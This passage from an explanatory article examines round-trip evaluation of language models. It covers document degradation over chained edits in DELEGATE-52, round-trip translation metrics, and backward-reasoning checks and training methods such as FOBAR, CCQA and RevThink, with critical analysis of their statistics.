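Every model lost between about 3 and 8 points to small falls, and the best models lost as much this way as many of the weaker ones. (The weakest models' losses look smaller here because their large failures had left them little to lose.) The strong models did better because they had critical failures less often. In relays where Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure, it lost an average of about 50 points to them (19.2 divided by 0.381). GPT-5.4 lost about 48. Someone who checks a few of Gemini's documents could easily miss a relay that lost half its content.

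GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had critical failures about equally often on the first trip, but by the tenth, GPT-5 had failed in 71.5% of relays and GPT-5.4 in 55.2%. A one-trip test would have missed most of that difference.

The damage can be missing content or wrong content. To separate them, the team counted each document's elements, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If the original has n elements, the result has m, and the score is s, then

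coverage = min(m/n, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s.

Suppose a ledger with 40 entries comes back with 38 and scores 0.80. Coverage (38/40) is 0.95, so deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.15. In the 38 fields where counting entries made sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content, because the document stays about the same length. The method somewhat overstates corruption, because if a model drops three entries and invents three others, coverage is still 1 and the deletions count as corruption.

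### Python, document length and distractors

Python was the clearest exception to the decline. Microsoft's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gives an average loss of less than 1% for Python over a relay. Strong models lost 19% to 34% across the whole benchmark.

The team thinks models do best in fields where developers can check answers automatically, because developers train models heavily in those fields. This is plausible, but each field has only about six documents. One reader on the forum Hacker News wondered whether the benchmark's method of scoring Python partly explained why models did well in it, and whether they would do as well in other programming languages.

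GPT-5.2 did best on repetitive, highly structured documents and worst on ordinary prose. On single round trips it averaged 97.3 in science and engineering, 95.6 in code and configuration, and 89.9 in everyday documents. These scores reflect the damage from only one trip, so the differences could grow when trips are chained.

Longer documents degraded more. The team took one long document from each of five fields and cut it down to several sizes, keeping the edits the same and leaving out the distractors. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 after one and 59.9 after ten.

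The harm from document size accumulates over a relay. The team says it "snowballs", but their figures don't show it accelerating. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one trip and 3.6 after ten, a fivefold increase. If size had lowered the score by another 0.7 points on every trip, the increase would have been tenfold. The figures also come from only one model and five documents.

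Removing the distractors, which were irrelevant files, raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one trip and 6.3 after ten. GPT-5.2's score rose by 0.7 and 8.4 points. In these two models the effect grew faster than the number of trips, though chance may have affected gains as small as 0.4 and 0.7. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower without distractors after one trip, but 2.8 points higher after ten. A short test would have shown little harm from the distractors.

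### Did the models attempt the edits?

In the compliance check described earlier, GPT-5.4 judged that models attempted at least part of the edit in 94% of steps, though only part of it in 17%. It saw the instruction and the document before and after each step, and chose among eight verdicts, including "fully executed", "partially executed" and "not executed". It did not judge whether the result was correct.

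The models did not comply at all in 3.0% of steps, for example returning the document unchanged or writing something unrelated. In round trips that scored below 20, they still attempted the edit in 82.3% of steps. In another 8% of those steps, earlier damage had made the instruction impossible to follow, for instance because the part to be edited no longer existed.

These results make it unlikely that the low scores come from models refusing to do the work. However, the exact percentages don't describe the whole experiment, because the team sampled from five score ranges to compare them. The judge was also one of the models under test.

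### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main experiment, a model had to write out the whole document at every step, even if most of it should have stayed the same. In another version, the team let four GPT models read, write and delete files and run Python code, but all four did worse with these tools.

| Model | Without tools, after ten trips | With tools | Edits made with code only (%) | Edits made by writing files only (%) |
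|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10 | 75 |

The programmer Simon Willison objected on Hacker News that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Current coding agents have commands that replace or insert a short piece of text and leave the rest of the file alone. Willison acknowledged that the models could have made such edits through Python, but found that the prompt left the choice of method to them. He thinks the results reflect the design of the tools more than the models.

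The table partly supports this objection. The two models that often used code lost about 3 points with tools, while the two that mostly wrote whole files lost 8 or 9. But there are only four models, and the newer ones may have handled tools better in general.

But commands for replacing short passages would help with only some of these edits. Splitting a ledger by category moves every entry, leaving no large untouched part to protect. A script could do this without retyping anything, but GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and gained nothing overall. In the same discussion, a developer of coding tools doubted that search-and-replace was more accurate than a full rewrite. Another commenter reported that Claude Code loses comments when it moves part of a function to another file. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that better commands wouldn't remove every error.

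Microsoft accepts part of the criticism in its clarification. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking, and the benchmark's tools as simplified and unrepresentative of commercial systems. It also says that the results don't measure overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction, and aren't an argument against using AI at work. The original paper had called current models "unreliable delegates". Microsoft says that production systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks and specialised tools. That is reasonable, but Microsoft, which sells such systems, gives no figures for how much these measures help.

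Later work on other tests suggests that the set-up does matter. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editing system that tracks which parts of a document depend on one another. Across six models, edited documents were consistent 76% of the time with this system and 56% when the models worked on the full document. The gain was largest for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 53% to 80%.

A plain instruction can help too. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much models change code beyond what a repair needs. When the prompt explicitly addressed unnecessary changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by about half, and the share of its repairs that worked rose from 85.8% to 87.7%. DELEGATE-52 might therefore show less damage if every prompt told the model to change only what the task requires.

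Still, *DocOps* (2026) found that agents with more developed tools also did substantially worse on tasks that required tracking changes over many steps and preserving a document's structure. Its tasks use documents in their native file formats, so its results can't be compared directly with DELEGATE-52's.

Nobody appears to have repeated the DELEGATE-52 experiment with stronger tools or with models released after March 2026. Newer models may well score much higher, since GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished its relays at 14.7 and GPT-5.4 reached 71.5 16 months later. There is also no human baseline to show how well a careful office worker would do on the same twenty edits.

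### Reasoning or faithful copying?

DELEGATE-52 measures faithful preservation more directly than it measures reasoning. In the charity's ledger example, deciding which file an entry belongs in is the step that takes some thought. If the model wrongly puts the train ticket in the office file but leaves its details unchanged, the merge still restores the ledger perfectly. But if it copies 62 as 26, the error remains after the merge and the score falls, even if the ticket was filed correctly.

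A relay also involves a lot of copying. Without tools, a model that rewrites a 4,000-token document at each of twenty steps writes about 80,000 tokens, most of which should be copied unchanged.

But copying alone doesn't explain the losses. After ten round trips, GPT-5.4 finished 12.9 points below a perfect score when it repeated one edit and 33.1 points below when the edits varied, although it wrote out the document the same number of times in both cases. Most of the damage must therefore depend on what the model has to do to the document. Part of this could still be a kind of copying error, since each new format gives the model different details to lose. Repeating an edit can also do less damage because a model that always drops the same footnote can lose it only once.

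Harder edits also scored lower. In 14,973 single round trips with GPT-5.2, the average score fell from 94.0 for edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 for those that needed five. Edits that split and merge documents, like the one on the ledger, scored below average, but the correlation was only −0.08, so whether an edit involves splitting and merging is a very weak predictor of how well a particular round trip will go.

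A control relay could separate the two abilities. The examiner would give the model the same documents and distractors and ask it to return each document unchanged, twenty times in fresh sessions. Any loss would come from copying. In a second relay, the model could write a short program for each edit and the examiner would run it, so the model would never have to reproduce the unchanged text. The remaining errors would come mainly from misunderstanding the document or the instruction.

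## Does a better round-trip score predict better one-way performance?

Models with better round-trip scores usually perform better on one-way tasks too, but a round-trip score is a much weaker guide to whether a particular answer is right. Errors that average out over thousands of items can still make the result for a single item worthless. Training small models to reason in both directions has also improved their answers to ordinary questions, though the gains in mathematics are mostly small and may have other causes.

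### Somers's experiments with translation websites

In the early 2000s, people often used round trips to judge free translation websites. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether this works.

Somers sent four texts of about 100 sentences each through five translation websites and back, for a total of 20 round trips. Somers scored each forward translation on its similarity to a human translation, and each returned text on its similarity to the original. With BLEU, which is based on the words and short phrases two texts share, the two scores were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. With the F-score, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still thought far too low to be useful.

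Somers also checked whether a round trip can identify texts that are hard to translate. One website translated three hard texts and three easy ones, including *Goldilocks* and some weather forecasts. The easy texts had better forward translations, but all six had similar round-trip BLEU scores.

Bad translations often looked good when translated back. For example, one website turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, then turned that back into "tit for tat". When these systems couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and translating it back restored much the same words. Somers's one doubt about the result was that both measures reward matching words even in a sentence that makes no sense. Human ratings might have given a different answer.

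### Copied words and the choice of measure

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blame the poor results of that period on copying. Older systems often left words they didn't know untranslated. An English word left in a German sentence is an error in a forward test, but it is already correct when the sentence is translated back into English.

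To test this, the team trained statistical systems, an older type, for six translation directions. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they dropped them.

These figures overstate how well the scores ranked the systems. Kendall's τ, which considers only rank order, ranged from −0.40 to 0.20 with copying and from 0.20 to 1.00 without it. The systems in each comparison appear to have been versions of one program with a single setting changed. A near-perfect correlation with a weak match in rank order suggests that one or two versions scored very differently from the rest. Copying clearly distorts round-trip scores, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't test the websites that Somers used.

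The choice of measure also matters, since changing it alone moved Somers's correlation from −0.04 to 0.61. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) compared the meaning of the original and returned texts instead of their wording, and its quality estimates worked consistently for both statistical and neural systems.

### Where the round trip starts

Neural systems copy fewer words from the input than statistical systems do. Zhuo and colleagues found that, when translating from German to English, a neural system copied about 9% of words and a statistical system 17%. Most of the words the neural system copied were names that are the same in both languages. The team then tested two neural systems on 380 translation directions among 20 languages.

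An examiner testing how well a system translates from language A into language B can start the round trip in either language. The correlations between round-trip and forward scores varied with the system and the measure.

| Round trip | Correlation with the A→B score |
|---|---|
| A→B→A | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| B→A→B | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The trip that starts in B predicts better because its last step is the translation from A into B. This makes it nearly a forward test, except that the text in A is a machine translation. In this experiment, its result and the forward translation also had the same reference text. People who try out a translation website usually make the other trip, starting from the text they want to translate.

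These correlations also measure whether round trips identify the languages that a system handles badly, while Somers wanted to know which system to use. Identifying weak languages is easier, because a system with little training text in a language will tend to do badly on both tests. When Zhuo and colleagues ranked five systems on news texts in ten translation directions, the average correlation was 0.86 for trips that started in B and 0.58 for trips that started in A. The second figure is close to the 0.61 that Somers dismissed, although the two calculations aren't strictly comparable.

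Round-trip measures predicted human ratings of single-sentence translations poorly. The best combination of measures had a correlation with human ratings of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. An existing program for estimating translation quality reached 0.47 and 0.64 without a round trip. Adding the round-trip measures raised its correlations to 0.48 and 0.67.

A ranking based on round trips is also easy to cheat. The team added two systems that copied words to groups of three to five genuine ones, and the correlation with forward quality fell to between −0.30 and −0.40. They then translated each system's output back with every system in the group and averaged the results, much like the substitution of reference programs described earlier. This identified both copying systems every time and raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.98. Among the genuine systems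 alone, the same method gave only 0.43 to 0.81, so much of the rise came from recognising two very bad systems.

### Ranking current language models

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, built a harder test for current models. A model translates 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and then back into English. Another language model marks the errors in the returned text. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time on chains of widely used languages. On chains that included languages with little training text, it passed 59% of the time, and the next-best model passed 32% of the time.

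To check that such scores are meaningful, the team compared scores from simpler round trips, through one language at a time, with ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation across six model versions was 0.94. Correlations with the same ratings were −0.09 for a multilingual mathematics test and −0.26 for a multilingual knowledge test.

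With six versions, a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. A random ranking would agree at least that closely once in 120 tries. But the six versions were only three models, each with and without extended reasoning. The ratings also come from users' votes on all kinds of answers, so they measure how well a model works in a language more than how well it translates into it.

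Skorobogat and colleagues also replied to the older criticisms. They wrote 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other features that might break a round trip, and models ranked in much the same order on these as on the main test (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). This doesn't answer Somers's criticism, because both scores come from round trips, and an error that cancels on the way back would inflate both. Their reading of the intermediate translations is better evidence, because it showed that strong models often kept awkward wording when translating back instead of tidying it up, so the errors stayed visible.

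*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that sends 100 English sentences through 29 languages, also lists as a limitation that its scores mix forward and backward quality. It uses round trips because human markers can't keep up with a constantly changing leaderboard.

There is fairly good evidence that round trips can rank models, including the correlation of 0.96 that Allamanis and colleagues found on two sets of coding problems. But each ranking covers only five to seven systems, so it is uncertain how well round trips separate systems of similar ability.

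### Filtering generated questions

An examiner can also use agreement to decide which individual items to keep. Alberti and colleagues kept a generated question only if another model gave the intended answer. Their models wrote 16 million questions about 8 million passages, and 5.6 million of the questions (35%) passed.

If the small samples that the team checked by hand are typical, the filter keeps 35 of every 100 generated questions, of which about 14 are correct, and discards 65, of which about 10 are correct. It raises the share of correct questions from about 24% to 39%, but discards roughly four in ten of the correct ones.

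This filter was good enough for selecting training data. On SQuAD2, a test of reading comprehension, extra training on about 3 million generated examples raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 78.7% to 80.1%, and filtered examples consistently helped more than unfiltered ones. But the filter would be a bad way to check a single answer, because most of the questions that passed it were wrong.

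### Checking arithmetic by working backwards

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced FOBAR, a similar check for mathematics. It hides one number in a problem and gives the model a proposed answer. The model must then work out the hidden number, and the proposed answer gains support if the model recovers that number correctly.

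An examiner tells a model that Rosa has 12 marbles, 3 more than Tom, and asks how many they have together. Tom has 9, so the answer is 21. To check this answer, the examiner replaces 12 with x, tells the model that the total is 21, and asks for x. Tom now has x − 3, so 2x − 3 = 21 and x = 12. The answer passes because x matches the original number.

The table shows the same check on wrong answers.

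| Error | Proposed answer | Backward step | Hidden number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds 12 and 9 incorrectly | 22 | 2x − 3 = 22 | 12.5 | Fails |
| The model thinks Tom has 3 more than Rosa, but only in the forward step | 27 | 2x − 3 = 27 | 15 | Fails |
| The model thinks Tom has 3 more than Rosa in both steps | 27 | 2x + 3 = 27 | 12 | Passes |

The answer 27 passes when the model misreads the problem the same way twice. That model would also reject the right answer, 21, because solving 2x + 3 = 21 gives 9 instead of 12.

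In this example, a model that reasons correctly in the backward step can't accept a wrong answer, because only the correct total, 21, leads back to Rosa's 12 marbles. A wrong answer can pass only if the model makes a mistake in the backward step or guesses the hidden number. Some hidden numbers are easy to guess, such as the 7 in "7 days a week", which the model can fill in without using the proposed answer.

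A correct answer can also fail the round trip. If 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each, they need 4 buses. But any number of pupils from 121 to 160 would need 4 buses, so a model can't recover the 130 from the answer.

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that backward checks like this one have brought moderate improvements over taking the most common of several answers, and that most of these methods are for mathematics, where it is usually clear how to reverse a problem.

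### Regenerating the question

*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) used a different check for small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model solves a problem five times. If at least three solutions agree, the method uses their answer. Otherwise, a separate model, trained for this purpose, reads the working in each solution and writes the question the solution seems to answer. The method then picks the solution whose regenerated question is most like the original in wording and meaning.

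CCQA and FOBAR should catch different mistakes. If a solution to the marble problem says that Tom has 15, the regenerated question will probably say that Tom has more marbles than Rosa, which doesn't match the original. But if it correctly says that Tom has 9 and adds 12 and 9 to get 22, the regenerated question may still match the original perfectly. FOBAR catches the addition error but can miss the misreading.

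Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.6% with CCQA on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 69.3% when taking the most common answer. Kim and Yoon emphasise the larger gain over a method in which the model reviews its own answers, which scored 53.8%. Across eight models and six sets of questions, CCQA did better than taking the most common answer in 36 comparisons, worse in five and the same in seven. The average gain was about 0.9 points.

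The gain is small partly because the check rarely runs. On GSM8K, the five solutions had no majority for about 36% of problems, and the most common answer was right for only 19% of those. An average gain of 1.4 points across all of GSM8K means the check raised this 19% to roughly 23%. The regenerated questions therefore contain only a little information about which answer is right.

The evidence that round trips pick out correct answers is consistent but weak. In translation, generated questions and arithmetic, items that pass the round trip are more likely to be correct, but many wrong items also pass.

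### Training models to reason backwards

Chen, Wang and colleagues used backward questions for training rather than for checking answers. Their method is called RevThink. A large teacher model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) solves each training question, writes a backward version of it and solves that too. The training data includes only examples where the forward answer is correct and the teacher judges the two directions consistent. A smaller student model then learns to solve the original question, write the backward one and solve it. In the final test, the student answers only ordinary questions.

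The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of questions about common sense, mathematics, tables, dates and logic.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| The teacher's forward solutions | 56.1 | 54.7 |
| The same, plus new forward questions | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| The same, plus a second solution to each question | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| RevThink | 63.2 | 61.2 |

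RevThink's headline gain of 13.5 points is measured against students with no extra training. Training on forward solutions alone achieves about half of that gain. The fairest comparison is with the strongest forward method, which also gave the students extra material. RevThink beat it by 5.7 points for Mistral and 4.5 for Gemma.

The advantage is uneven. Mistral's score on questions about dates rose from 49.1% with the best forward method to 70.4% with RevThink, and Gemma's score on questions about tables rose from 65.9% to 84.7%. Without those two results, the average advantage falls to 3.5 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Gemma. On GSM8K, Mistral gained 1.8 points and Gemma lost 0.2. The GSM8K results are surprising because arithmetic problems are among the easiest to reverse.

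Practice at the inverse step didn't help much by itself. Training Mistral only to solve reversed questions left its GSM8K score unchanged at 54.7% and slightly lowered its score on a set of common-sense questions. The benefit came from combining this practice with forward solutions and with writing the reversed questions. Even then, RevThink improved the inverse skill only modestly. The RevThink-trained student scored 32.1% on a reversed version of GSM8K, compared with 29.0% for the best forward method. It scored about 61% on the original problems.

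Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, trained newer models that already reason at length. They first fine-tuned the models on forward problems and on three kinds of backward problem written by DeepSeek-R1. In the first kind, a known and an unknown quantity swap places. In the second, the model has to work out which conditions lead to an intermediate result, and in the third, it has to find an error in a solution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, short correct solutions and a suitable choice between forward and backward reasoning.

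The first three columns of scores are averages over GSM8K, two harder mathematics tests and the team's own set of 300 backward problems. The last column leaves out the backward problems.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Total gain on the three public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 64.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 0.9 |
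| Qwen3 8B | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.9 | 0.7 |

(The paper gives 87.4 as the starting average for Qwen3 14B, but its four scores average 86.8.)

Only the weakest model improved much on the public tests. The hardest of these tests, AIME, seems to have had 60 problems, so the 1.7B and 8B models each solved one more problem than before. The 14B model solved the same number as before. Fine-tuning on the backward examples lowered the average scores of the two larger models, and the scores recovered only after reinforcement learning.

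The reinforcement learning may have helped for reasons unrelated to reasoning backwards. It shortened the two larger models' answers by 31% and 38%, and the test cut off any answer that reached 16,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues list this limit as one cause of errors, mainly in smaller models, so shorter answers alone could have raised some scores. They didn't train a comparison model the same way on only forward problems. RevThink has better controls, but its student models date from 2024. The evidence that backward training improves forward reasoning is therefore moderate for small, older models and weak for models that already reason at length.
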